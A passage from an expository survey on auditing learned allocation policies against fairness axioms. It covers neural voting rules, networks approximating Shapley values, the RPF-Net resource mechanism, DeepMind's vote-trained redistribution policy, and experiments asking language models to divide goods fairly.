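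Much of the network's score comes from its construction. It is anonymous by design, and averaging over renamings raised its overall score by 5.9 points, of which 5.5 came from neutrality. Penalties were less effective. The perceptron's training penalised violations of anonymity throughout, but it still violated the axiom on 22 per cent of profiles. Averaging over a random sample of relabellings did not guarantee the axioms either. With 12 renamings and ten reorderings for each, the perceptron satisfied neutrality on 86.8 per cent of profiles and anonymity on 89.8 per cent.

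With longer training, the word-embedding classifier's Condorcet score rose from 97.5 to 100 per cent, but its independence score fell from 46 to 34.8 per cent. Even with a penalty for violating independence, that score fell further, to 31.8 per cent. By Arrow's theorem, no rule can satisfy anonymity, the Pareto principle and independence together.

A network can score about the same as a known rule and still choose different winners. The best network's winners differed from those of each known rule on at least 9 per cent of profiles. In one election with eight voters, Borda, Copeland and Stable Voting all chose b, but the network chose a. Its outputs were 0.51 for a and 0.49 for b, and an alternative needed more than 0.5 to win.

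The average also depends on which axioms it includes. Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, trained networks to elect committees. For each training profile, they searched all possible committees for one that violated the fewest of their axioms, and the network learned to predict it. In elections with seven alternatives, the network's average violation rate over 13 axioms was 1.7 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent for Borda, the best of the established rules.

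That advantage comes from a single axiom, which requires a rule to elect a committee in which every member beats every non-member in a majority vote, if such a committee exists. The network violated it on 1.5 per cent of profiles and Borda on 12.5 per cent. Over the other 12 axioms, Borda did better, with an average violation rate of 1.3 per cent against the network's 1.7 per cent.

Caiata and colleagues tested only axioms that a rule can violate on a single profile, which leaves out neutrality and monotonicity. Their network is anonymous because its inputs only count voters, but nothing in its structure makes it neutral. They also trained a network on six axioms that together imply the rest. Its average violation rate was 3.8 per cent. It violated most of the six more often than the network trained on the full list, although the two did not cover exactly the same distributions. An auditor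 can skip axioms that follow from others, but including them in training may still be useful.

### Networks that divide a payoff

Cornelisse and colleagues trained networks to copy three solutions to weighted voting games. In a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 seats, for example, a coalition might need 50 seats to win a payoff of 1. Any two parties can then win together, so the Shapley value gives each 1/3. The *Banzhaf index* is the share of the other players' coalitions that a player turns from losing to winning by joining, which is 1/2 for each party. The *least core* contains the payoffs that minimize the largest excess, where a coalition's excess is what it could gain by breaking away. Here it gives each party 1/3, and any two parties could gain 1/3 by leaving the third.

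Each number of players from four to twenty had its own network, trained on 5,000 games. A single network for groups of varying size was trained on 17,500 games with four to ten players. The table gives the mean absolute error per player, except for the excess, where it is per game. The shifted games have weights from a distribution far from the training distribution.

| Target | Separate networks, training games | Separate networks, shifted games | Single network, training games | Single network, shifted games |
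|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.039 |
| Least core payoffs | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.045 |
| Least core excess | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.034 | 0.036 |

An error of 0.018 is about a sixth of the average Shapley payoff over these group sizes, which is about 0.10, although Cornelisse and colleagues describe these errors as low. For games with nine or more players, the targets were estimated by random sampling, so the errors do not measure the exact distance from the Shapley value.

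The single network showed no significant drop in performance on games with 11 to 20 players, more than it had seen in training. However, the average payoff halves between ten players and twenty, so the same absolute error would be twice as large relative to the payoff. Predictions of the least core's excess became abruptly worse beyond eight players, which is still within the training range. *Going with the Flow* (2025) uses a similar approach for the Banzhaf value in games on networks, and applies trained graph networks to larger graphs with more players without retraining them.

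The largest errors occurred where the correct payoffs jump. In the parliament above, raising the quota just past 51 seats drops the smallest party's Shapley value from 1/3 to 0, because it can no longer reach the quota with either large party. A continuous network cannot reproduce this jump, so its payoff for the smallest party must be wrong by at least 1/6 on one side or the other close to this quota. More training data would narrow the range of quotas with large errors but could not eliminate those errors.

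This difficulty does not arise for a division policy that copies one of the five standard rules, because their awards change continuously with the claims and the estate. A network could in principle approximate those awards on every problem. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open whether their method works for the nucleolus, which gives the Talmud awards for a claims problem.

They did not test equal treatment of equals, monotonicity or consistency. Equal treatment would be easy to check, but it applies to more than players with equal weights. Parties with 49 seats and 2 seats have the same Shapley value when they can complete the same coalitions, so a network that copies the Shapley value has to treat them equally despite their very different inputs. An auditor who looked only for players with equal weights would miss these cases, and would find almost no equal weights in the sampled games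 because the weights came from a continuous range.

### Gains from misreporting

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money*, studied how to allocate several resources among people who report how much they want of each and how much they value it. They measured *exploitability*, the most one person could gain by misreporting while everyone else tells the truth. They compared a learned mechanism, RPF-Net, with the *proportional fairness* mechanism, which maximises the product of everyone's utilities.

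With a single resource and equal weights, proportional fairness gives everyone the same amount up to their demand. Despite the name, this is the constrained equal awards (CEA) rule, not the proportional rule. In the running example, each claimant receives 66.7. Nobody can gain by lying about their claim under CEA, because a claimant who is not paid in full gets nothing more by claiming more. Under the proportional rule, the claimant owed 100 could raise their award from 33.3 to 100 by claiming 500.

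When there are several resources, people can gain by lying about how much they value each one, even under proportional fairness. In one example with two people and two resources, a person gained 17 per cent by understating how much they valued the second resource. The partial allocation mechanism removes the incentive to lie by withholding some of the resources, but this is wasteful. RPF-Net is a compromise in which a network estimates what each person would try to obtain by lying, and the mechanism then maximises the product of utilities with a penalty for giving people those amounts.

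The table gives average results for two people and two resources. In the last row, the training data consisted of reports from people trying to exploit the proportional fairness mechanism.

| Mechanism | Product of utilities | Exploitability | Resources handed out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness | 0.0800 | 0.00370 | 56.6 |
| Partial allocation | 0.0222 | 0 | 26.2 |
| RPF-Net | 0.0797 | 0.00040 | 56.5 |
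| RPF-Net, trained on exploitative reports | 0.0798 | 0.00074 | 56.5 |

RPF-Net reduced average exploitability by 89 per cent with almost no loss in the product of utilities, but these averages include many problems where nothing was scarce. Each person wanted some of a given resource only half the time, and the supply was enough for either person alone. Under the stated distributions, neither resource was scarce in about 72 per cent of problems. Proportional fairness then gives everyone all they want, so nobody can gain by lying. In the remaining problems, the average exploitability of proportional fairness must have been about 3.6 times the figure in the table. Zumer and colleagues avoid this by studying only problems in which the claims exceed the estate, since all division rules give the same awards otherwise. An auditor who reports an average violation should likewise include only problems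 with scarcity.

Measuring exploitability also requires finding the lie that benefits a person most. Zeng and colleagues searched for it by repeatedly adjusting a report in the direction that raised the person's utility, and they acknowledge that this may miss the best lie. Their figures for RPF-Net are therefore lower bounds on the possible gains from lying. An and Du report the same problem in their review of learned auctions. When the search used in training is weak, a mechanism can appear truthful even though a stronger search would find profitable lies.

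For a single resource, exploitability is also informative about claims monotonicity. Suppose a policy awards 60 for a claim of 100 but only 45 for a claim of 150, with the other claims and the estate unchanged. Someone whose true claim is 150 can report 100 and gain 15. The largest gain from lying is at least as large as the worst violation of claims monotonicity, as long as no award exceeds the reported claim. A proof that nobody can gain more than 1 would therefore show that no award falls by more than 1 when a claimant's own claim grows. Neither an average gain nor a search that may miss the best lie can prove this.

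Most rules that satisfy claims monotonicity still reward people for exaggerating their claims. Of the five standard rules, only constrained equal awards (CEA) gives people no reason to exaggerate.

### Which axioms have been measured

The table lists what each study measured and some of the relevant properties it left out.

| Study | Output of the network | Measured | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
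| Hornischer and Terzopoulou | Winners of an election | Anonymity, neutrality, Condorcet, Pareto, independence | Monotonicity |
| Caiata and colleagues | A committee | 13 axioms that apply to one profile at a time | Anonymity, neutrality, monotonicity |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | Payoffs in a voting game | Payoff error, least core excess | Equal treatment, monotonicity, consistency |
| Zeng and colleagues | Amounts of several resources | Product of utilities, exploitability, share handed out | Equal treatment, resource and claims monotonicity, consistency |

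RPF-Net's final step guarantees that nobody receives more than they asked for and that the total stays within the supply. But RPF-Net also contains an ordinary network whose output can depend on the order in which people appear, so it may give identical people different amounts.

Some researchers design a network's structure to guarantee an axiom instead of measuring how well the trained network satisfies it. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) proves that its voting network is anonymous and neutral. *Learning Fair and Preferable Allocations through Neural Network* (2024) similarly presents a network whose allocations of indivisible items always satisfy envy-freeness up to one item, meaning that anyone who prefers another person's items to their own would stop doing so if some single item were removed from that person's share.

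### What accuracy guarantees

If a policy's awards are within δ of a resource-monotonic rule's awards on every problem, no award can fall by more than 2δ when the estate grows. If the rule also treats equals equally, the policy's awards to two people with equal claims can differ by at most 2δ, since one can be δ too high and the other δ too low.

Checking consistency takes more steps because the policy's own awards determine the second problem. Suppose s claimants remain and the rule is both consistent and resource monotonic.

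1. The policy's awards to the s claimants add up to within sδ of the total the rule would give them, so the reduced estate is wrong by at most sδ.
2. When the estate changes by some amount, all awards under a resource-monotonic rule move in the same direction, and the changes add up to that amount. No single award can therefore change by more than sδ.
3. Consistency means that, without the error in the estate, the rule would give each remaining claimant their original award. The policy's first and second awards can each add another error of δ.

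The two awards therefore differ by at most (s + 2)δ. The next table extends the argument to other axioms, assuming in each case that the rule itself satisfies the axiom. For the two composition axioms, the argument also requires the rule to be consistent and to satisfy both, which together ensure that no award changes by more than the total change in the claims and the estate. The last column is for three claimants and δ = 1, with two claimants remaining in the consistency check.

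| Axiom | Largest possible violation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of equals, anonymity | 2δ | 2 |
| Resource monotonicity, claims monotonicity | 2δ | 2 |
| Self-duality, claims truncation invariance | 2δ | 2 |
| Homogeneity, when amounts are multiplied by k | (k + 1)δ | 3 for k = 2 |
| Consistency, when s claimants remain | (s + 2)δ | 4 |
| Composition down, n claimants | (n + 2)δ | 5 |
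| Composition up, n claimants | (n + 3)δ | 6 |

The limit for consistency can be tightened because the simpler argument counts a claimant's own error twice. Let e be the error in the policy's first award to Ann, and T the total error for everyone who remains, including her. If T is positive, the rule gives Ann between 0 and T more in the reduced problem than in the original. Relative to the policy's first award, the change is between −e and T − e, where T − e is the total error in the other remaining claimants' awards and cannot exceed (s − 1)δ. The same reasoning works if T is negative. Adding δ for the policy's second evaluation gives a limit of sδ when at least two claimants remain. For a pair, the limit is 2δ, half of what the simpler argument allows.

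Small errors can add up in large groups. Suppose one person claims 1,000 and nine people claim 100 each, from an estate of 200. Constrained equal losses (CEL) gives the whole estate to the largest claimant. A policy that also gives 1 to each small claimant has no error larger than 1, but its awards total 209. If one small claimant leaves and the auditor uses the sum of the remaining awards as the new estate, CEL gives all 208 to the largest claimant, whose award rises by 8.

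This effect is more limited if the policy's awards always sum to the estate, because the errors of the claimants who remain must cancel the errors of those who leave. If one of ten claimants leaves, the reduced estate is wrong by at most δ, and the limit for consistency is 3δ instead of 11δ. A policy that outputs shares of the estate meets this condition automatically.

Researchers who estimate Shapley values have derived similar guarantees. *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (2022) restates the fairness axioms with error terms, so that players with equal Shapley values must get similar estimates instead of identical ones. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) analyzes a method that clusters participants to save computation. It proves that participants who contribute nothing get exactly nothing and that equal participants in the same cluster get exactly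 the same value, but equal participants in different clusters may get slightly different values.

The limits also let an auditor infer a minimum error from an axiom violation. If a policy awards 60 and 40 to two people with equal claims, its error on that problem must be at least 10 relative to any rule that treats equals equally. The auditor can therefore show that the policy is inaccurate without knowing which of these rules it was supposed to copy.

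### Why average error is not enough

δ has to cover the largest error on any problem, so an average error cannot replace it. Suppose a policy copies the Talmud rule in the running example, except when the estate is between 200 and 200.6, where it pays the smallest claims first. If the estate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 600, this affects one problem in 1,000, and the average error per award is only about 0.05. But when the estate rises from 199 to 200.3, the largest claimant's award falls from 74.5 to zero.

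The average error limits how often large errors occur. If the average error per award is m and there are n claimants, some award is wrong by more than t in at most a fraction nm/t of problems. A resource monotonicity check compares two problems, so an award can fall by more than 2t in at most a fraction 2nm/t of checks, if both problems follow the distribution used to measure the average.

This limit is useless for the errors that Cornelisse and colleagues report. With ten players, an average error of 0.018 and t = 0.05, it is 720 per cent. The average error would have to be about 144 times smaller to bring the limit down to 5 per cent. For the consistency axiom, even an extremely small average error may not help, because removing claimants creates problems that may be rare in the original distribution.

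When the target rule is known, an auditor with access to the weights could try to prove a limit on the policy's largest error. CEA, CEL and the Talmud rule are piecewise linear for a fixed number of claimants, so a small ReLU network can compute each exactly. A verifier could then compare the policy with the target rule's network on the same inputs. A single proof that no award differs by more than δ would limit violations of every axiom the rule satisfies. For the consistency axiom, the proof would also have to cover the smaller groups that remain after claimants leave.

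## A redistribution policy trained on human votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to win votes from the people whose money it divided. The networks in the studies of voting and payoffs learned from a known rule or a list of axioms, but nobody chose this policy's axioms in advance. An auditor therefore has to work out afterwards which ones it satisfies.

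### The game and three baseline rules

Four people play ten rounds. In each round, player i receives an endowment of eᵢ coins, puts cᵢ of them into a public fund and keeps the rest. The fund is multiplied by 1.6, and the policy divides all of it among the players. One "head" player has 10 coins per round, and the three "tail" players each have 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, the same for all three. If C is the sum of the contributions and yᵢ is the payout to player i, the three baseline rules are:

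- strict egalitarian: yᵢ = 1.6C/4
- libertarian: yᵢ = 1.6cᵢ
- liberal egalitarian: yᵢ = 1.6C·ρᵢ/P, where ρᵢ = cᵢ/eᵢ is the fraction of the endowment that player i contributes and P is the sum of these fractions

Suppose the endowments are (10, 4, 4, 4) and the players contribute 5, 4, 2 and 0 coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6.

| Endowment | Contribution | Fraction | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
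|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1/2 | 4.4 | 8 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute, so the player who contributes nothing ends the round with 8.4 coins, including the 4 they kept, while the player who contributes everything ends with 4.4. Under the libertarian rule, a player gets back 1.6 coins for each coin, so contributing always leaves them with more, but the head player gets further ahead. The liberal egalitarian rule treats a tail player's 2 coins the same as the head player's 5, which can discourage the head player from contributing. If everyone contributes everything, each player gets 8.8 coins, although the head player could have kept 10.

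In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players with 2 or 4 coins learned to contribute more, but the head player's contributions stayed flat.

### Training on simulated votes

Training a network on live games would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers first trained recurrent networks to imitate how people had played in pilot games. These simulated players also voted. The probability that one of them voted for policy A over policy B was

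1/(1 + e^(−1.4(a − b))),

where a and b are the player's total payouts under A and B, each divided by the player's endowment. The policy itself is a network that takes in the four endowments, contributions and fractions, and outputs four shares of the fund. Training adjusted it to win as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among blends of the three baselines.

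The voting formula already favours some players over others. In a close vote, a coin paid to a tail player with an endowment of 4 counts two and a half times as much as a coin paid to the head player. The formula does fit how people voted. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the study, reports that payout relative to endowment was the only measure that predicted votes when the policy was put against each of its four rivals. People's answers about which policy would be better for them individually also predicted votes far better than their answers about fairness or cooperation. The votes therefore resemble the choices of people bargaining over their own money more than the judgments of an impartial arbitrator.

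### How people voted

Each group played ten rounds under the learned policy and ten under a rival, in an order that varied between groups, then voted on which to play again for money. The chance of replaying a policy equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically. Players learned how each policy worked only by playing under it. The table gives the percentage of votes for the learned policy, and the breakdown by endowment comes from the preprint. The last column is for a policy trained on simulated players who maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people.

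| Endowments | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian | Policy trained on rational players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 2, 2) | 56.8 | 62.2 | 43.5 | 55.4 |
| (10, 4, 4, 4) | 70.3 | 66.7 | 51.8 | 51.4 |
| (10, 6, 6, 6) | 62.8 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 66.7 |
| (10, 8, 8, 8) | 68.8 | 57.5 | 51.1 | 64.5 |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 70.7 | 59.8 | 64.5 | 48.0 |
| All | 66.2 | 60.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 |

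Overall, the learned policy reportedly won 951 of 1,744 votes (54.5 per cent) against the liberal egalitarian rule, but the preprint's counts by endowment add up to 951 of 1,768 (53.8 per cent). In the two most unequal conditions combined, it won 47.4 per cent, and Koster and colleagues report no reliable difference. With endowments of (10, 2, 2, 2) alone, it won 43.5 per cent of 372 votes, which would be about 2.5 standard errors below half if the votes were independent. Votes within a group are correlated, which weakens the evidence, but the policy may well have lost in the most unequal condition.

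When all endowments are equal, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are the same. The figures of 59.8 and 64.5 per cent in the last condition therefore measure the same contest twice, and the combined figure is 63.3 per cent. The two separate figures differ by almost five points, which suggests how much a single entry in the table can vary by chance.

The policy trained on rational players paid out mainly to the tail players when endowments were unequal. The head player soon stopped contributing, and the groups earned less overall than under the policy trained on imitations of people.

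The researchers also recruited 61 people who had played before, trained them for up to an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won as referees. With endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4), the learned policy won 62.4 per cent of the votes against them. The referees were less willing than the policy to give the head player a low payout, and did less to reward tail players who contributed most of what they had. They could take earlier rounds into account, which the network could not, but they had only three full practice games and a short refresher. The network had about five million simulated games under its own policy, so the comparison is weak evidence of what people could design with more practice.

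In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) removed both the fixed opponent and the hand-written voting formula. They had groups play two games under the same policy, without telling them it was the same, and vote for one of the games. The games differed only because people behaved differently each time. A model trained on these votes then guided the next version of the policy. After seven cycles with 1,656 people, the policy won 54.3 per cent of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, almost the same share as the original policy. The p-value was just under 0.06, so the result could plausibly be due to chance.

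### Why this is not a claims problem

In a claims problem the claims and the estate are given, but here people choose their contributions, which create the fund, and each payout influences what they contribute next. If a player's claim is their contribution after growth, 1.6cᵢ, the claims add up to exactly the fund. Every division rule then pays everyone in full, which is the libertarian outcome. If the claim is the contribution before growth, the fund exceeds the claims. In the example, the liberal egalitarian rule also pays 8.8 to a player whose contribution grew to only 6.4, whereas a division rule never pays anyone more than their claim.

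Many of the axioms still make sense for payouts, with contributions and endowments together taking the place of claims.

### What the network's structure guarantees

The policy satisfies anonymity by construction. It is a graph network in which each player is a node. One function computes a message between every pair of players from their data, and another combines the sum of a player's incoming messages with that player's own data. Because the same functions apply to every player, reordering the players only reorders the shares, and two players with the same endowment and contribution get the same payout. The network's final step makes the shares positive and sum to one, so the policy always pays out the whole fund.

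The network takes endowments into account, so the head player and a tail player who both contribute 4 coins can receive different payouts, as they do under the liberal egalitarian rule. This gives richer players a reason to hide part of their endowment. In the example, a head player who passed off an endowment of 10 as 5 would seem to have contributed everything, and their payout under the liberal egalitarian rule would rise from 4.4 to 7.04. The learned policy broadly follows that rule, so outside a laboratory it would probably need verified endowments. Tacchetti and colleagues note more generally that policies trained this way have no guarantee against strategic behaviour.

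Resource monotonicity also holds, but only because the network has no input for the growth factor. If the factor were 2 instead of 1.6 and the contributions stayed the same, the shares would not change and every payout would be a quarter larger.

### What the payout plots show

The researchers plotted the head player's share of the fund against the fraction of their endowment that the head player contributes and the average fraction that the tail players contribute. They also plotted the payouts people received in the experiments against their contributions. In both plots, the policy mostly rewards the fraction contributed, as the liberal egalitarian rule does. Unlike that rule, it pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their endowment.

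The penalty for players who contribute less than half their coins cannot depend on a fixed threshold. Suppose all four players have 10 coins and contribute 2 each. Anonymity requires equal shares, so everyone gets 3.2 coins, well above their contribution. The penalty can therefore only apply to players who contribute less than others do.

The plots support the claim that, on average, a player's payout rises with their own contribution, which is one form of monotonicity. Where a player's share of the fund does not fall, their payout must rise, because the extra contribution makes the fund larger. But the plots average over the three tail players. With endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4), tail contributions of (4, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 2) appear at the same point. If one tail player's payout fell when they contributed more, larger shares for the other two could hide the drop.

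Another property to test is that nobody loses when someone else contributes more. The liberal egalitarian rule fails this test. If the fourth player in the example contributes 4 coins instead of nothing, the fund grows from 17.6 to 24, but the payouts to the others fall from (4.4, 8.8, 4.4) to (4, 8, 4). Neither the strict egalitarian nor the libertarian rule has this problem. Koster and colleagues note in their preprint that the learned policy gives head and tail players a strong incentive to "compete to contribute more". That suggests the policy may fail too, but the plots of averages cannot show whether individual players lose.

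### Consistency and scale

The study provides no evidence about consistency because every game had four players. For a policy that sets shares regardless of the fund's size, consistency means that the ratio between two players' payouts does not depend on which other players are present. The liberal egalitarian rule satisfies this because the ratio is always ρᵢ/ρⱼ. In the learned network, every player's data can affect the ratio between any two others.

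A graph network can process three players as well as four, so an auditor with access to it could run the check with one player removed. But the result would describe how the network behaves outside the conditions it was trained for. Keeping the departed player in the game with a contribution of zero would not work, because the network would treat that player as a free rider. If the player's endowment were also set to zero, the fraction of the endowment contributed would be 0/0, which is undefined.

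Scale invariance, or homogeneity, is untested for a similar reason. The head player always had 10 coins, so no two problems are scaled copies of each other. The network takes in numbers of coins as well as fractions, and nothing in its structure keeps the shares the same when every amount doubles. The payout plots use fractions on both axes, so they could not show such a change.

The policy did not need either property to win votes in a four-player game with fixed stakes, but both would matter if someone used it for groups of different sizes or for larger sums.

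### What the public data allow

With access to the network, an auditor could check monotonicity in every game the experiments allowed, without sampling or a solver. Contributions are whole numbers of coins, and anonymity means the order of the players doesn't matter. With endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4), the three tail players can contribute in 35 distinct ways and the head player in 11, which makes 385 problems. The table's last column gives the number of rounds people played under the learned policy in the experiments above, excluding those with human referees.

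| Endowments | Distinct problems | Rounds played |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 2, 2) | 110 | 2,040 |
| (10, 4, 4, 4) | 385 | 1,980 |
| (10, 6, 6, 6) | 924 | 1,940 |
| (10, 8, 8, 8) | 1,815 | 2,050 |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 1,001 | 2,040 |
| All | 4,235 | 10,050 |

The network does not seem to be public. The repository released by DeepMind, where most of the researchers worked, describes a notebook that loads the experimental data but no trained network. Someone could train a new network from the published description, but it would not be the policy that people voted on.

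The data still allow a partial audit. Because the policy has no memory, each recorded round shows its payouts for one set of contributions, as a query would. An auditor could find pairs of rounds that differ in only one player's contribution, then check whether that player's payout rose with their contribution and whether anyone else's fell. The records probably cover the first two conditions best, where there are many rounds for each possible problem. Coverage will be uneven, though, since most head players began by contributing 0, 5 or 10 coins. Data of this kind cannot test consistency or scale invariance.

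### Can a simple rule describe the policy?

A policy that closely follows a simple rule is easier to understand and audit. Koster and colleagues left memory out of the 2022 network partly for this reason, and argue that its policy can be put into words. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the policy as a hybrid that pays people according to the fraction they contribute and punishes those who contribute little. They add that it rewarded contributions more than proportionally when endowments were equal.

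These descriptions are not precise enough to calculate a payout. One formula with the right general shape gives each player a share proportional to ρᵢᵏ, with k above 1. If the head player contributes half of their endowment and everyone else contributes everything, the head player's share is 14 per cent under the liberal egalitarian rule, where k is 1, and 4 per cent when k is 3. The formula is consistent and scale-invariant, and a player's payout rises with their own contribution. An auditor could fit k to the recorded rounds and measure the largest error. If the formula fitted poorly, the auditor would know that the policy depends on something the verbal description leaves out.

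In the group's later common-pool study, Koster and colleagues built a simple rule that matched the learned policy's total gains with less inequality. However, offers under the two policies were related somewhat differently to what players had returned in earlier and later rounds. In a later, larger experiment, a retrained network produced slightly higher gains than the simple rule, again with more inequality.

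Players also found the simple rule easier to understand, but the researchers had explained how that rule worked and had described only the aim of the learned policy. Some of the players' preference for the simple rule may therefore be due to the explanation.

Oin and colleagues compared decisions directly, in a simulated game where people share overlapping pools with their neighbours in a network. They approximated their learned policy with a weighted mixture of equal shares, shares proportional to contributions, and giving the whole pool to the person at its centre. The weights depend on the average wealth of the pool's members. On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the mixture's shares differed from the policy's by only 0.002 on average. But equal and proportional shares were often almost the same when the members were rich, so the data could not determine the weights.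 The weights also change in steps, so a small increase in wealth can cause a jump in someone's share, which an auditor would have to check separately.

A second version, whose weights also depend on how many neighbours the person at the centre has, did better than the learned policy on new networks and over longer periods. The researchers had trained the learned policy on games of 200 steps and tested it over 20,000. A simplified rule can therefore be better to deploy, but auditing it would not show which axioms the learned policy satisfies.

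### Majorities and minorities

Koster and colleagues worry that a policy trained to win votes could favour the many at the expense of the few, the "tyranny of the majority". They consider the problem less acute in their game because disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one, as in real income distributions. For wider use, they suggest changing the training objective to protect minorities, as laws often do. They also present the method as a way to develop policies, which people would then decide whether to adopt. Tacchetti and colleagues raise the same worry and mention other voting rules and more careful selection of voters as partial remedies.

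The reply works for this game largely because the majority needs the minority's contributions. With endowments of (10, 2, 2, 2), the head player owns 10 of the 16 coins. The policy trained on rational players neglected that player, who stopped contributing, and everyone earned less. A vote-maximising policy has to pay the head player enough to keep them contributing, even though they have only one vote.

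A poor minority would not have this protection. If three players had 10 coins each and the fourth had 2, a policy could win three of the four votes while paying the fourth player almost nothing, and the others would lose little if that player stopped contributing. Anonymity would not prevent this, because it lets a policy treat people differently according to their endowments. The voting formula might help, since it gives more weight to coins paid to poorer players. Koster and colleagues did not test the policy with a single poor player, but anyone with access to the network could do so, starting with endowments of (10, 10, 10, 2).

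## Language models asked to divide resources

Anyone can use a language model as an allocation policy by describing a claims problem in words and asking for amounts. This needs no special training, and the same model can handle any number of claimants. No one appears to have tested language models, or other learned policies, against the axioms for claims problems. The closest experiments ask models to share out whole objects that people value differently.

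In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave ten problems of this kind to four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model answered every problem 100 times at temperature 1, which lets the answers vary. A small example illustrates some of the properties they looked for. Ann values objects A, B and C at 45, 20 and 35, and Bob values them at 35, 40 and 25. Whoever divides the objects may throw some away.

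| Ann gets | Bob gets | Value to Ann | Value to Bob | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 45 | 40 | Envy-free |
| C | A | 35 | 35 | Equitable |
| A | B and C | 45 | 65 | Maximin |
| A and C | B | 80 | 40 | Highest total |

A division is *envy-free* if nobody values another person's objects more than their own. It is *equitable* if the gap between the best-off and worst-off person is as small as possible. Here the equitable division is not envy-free, because Ann would rather have Bob's object, which she values at 45. A *maximin* division makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, and only the third row gives both people at least 45. Throwing everything away is both envy-free and equitable, so neither property is enough by itself.

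### Equal outcomes or no envy

The ten problems come from *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly* (2007), in which Herreiner and Puppe gave them to 267 economics and law students in Bonn. The table shows the percentage of answers with each property. One answer can have several properties.

| Property | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equitable | 30.7 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
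| Envy-free | 43.8 | 40.9 | 51.1 | 25.8 | 38.6 |
| Maximin | 34.4 | 33.3 | 24.1 | 13.6 | 14.4 |
| Highest total | 12.4 | 24.3 | 17.0 | 36.2 | 16.8 |

The models differed from people mainly in proposing equitable divisions less often. Only Claude proposed envy-free divisions more often than people did. People proposed envy-free divisions more often than equal ones, partly because most of the problems have several envy-free divisions but only one equal one. One problem has 28 envy-free divisions and a single perfectly equal one.

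The difference is clearest in a problem where the two properties conflict. One division of four objects among three people is worth 45 to each of them. Another is envy-free and worth 48, 60 and 52, so everyone would be better off. The students still chose the equal division more often than the envy-free one, by 32.6 to 28.1 per cent. GPT-4o proposed the equal division once in 100 answers, and the other models never did. GPT-4o and Claude most often proposed the envy-free one, in 43 and 57 per cent of answers. Llama usually chose the division with the highest total, which is worth 48, 20 and 97 to the three people.

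People do not always put equality first. In a similar problem, the equal and the envy-free division each got 26.2 per cent of the choices. Among students who chose one of these two, 68 per cent of the law students and 46 per cent of the economics students chose the envy-free one. But in the bargaining experiments in *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2009), people mostly compared how well off each person was, and envy-freeness mattered only where other criteria did not apply.

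### Proposing a division and choosing one

For five of the problems, Hosseini and Khanna also gave the models a menu of four or five divisions. In the problem where GPT-4o had proposed the equal division once and Claude never had, both chose it from the menu more than 80 per cent of the time. Across all five problems, Gemini chose the equal division in less than 2 per cent of answers and Llama in less than 1 per cent.

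One reason for the difference is that an equal division is hard to find. Four objects can be divided among three people in 256 ways, including those that leave objects unassigned. When Hosseini and Khanna told the models to give everyone exactly the same value in one four-object problem, GPT-4o succeeded in 13 of 100 answers and Claude in 6. Claude succeeded 96 times when told to maximise the total value in the same problem. A model's failure to propose equal divisions is therefore weak evidence that it gives equality little weight. The menu results, however, suggest that Gemini and Llama did give it little weight. When every option was unequal, Gemini chose the most unequal one in 93 per cent of answers to one problem, and Llama did so in 73 per cent.

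The models' explanations suggest that they often handed out objects one at a time to people who valued them highly. In the example with Ann and Bob, giving each person their favourite object produces the envy-free division in the first row, while giving each object to whoever values it most produces the highest total, in the last row. Neither procedure produces the equal division. Herreiner and Puppe's students also justified their answers mostly by describing a procedure, usually giving people their favourite objects, but many cared about equality too.

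An auditor who gives a language model a claims problem faces the same ambiguity. If a claimant's award falls when the estate grows, the model may have applied a different standard of fairness or made an arithmetic mistake. The claimant loses the same amount either way, but the two causes need different remedies.

### Larger samples and newer models

A larger experiment did not support the finding that models favour envy-free divisions. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for "fair" divisions in tens of thousands of random problems. The models achieved 92 to 94 per cent of the highest possible total value, but averaged only 35, 36 and 17 per cent on envy-freeness up to one item, where 100 per cent means that the axiom holds. An algorithm that maximises the product of people's values always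 satisfies the axiom and still reached 86 per cent of the highest total.

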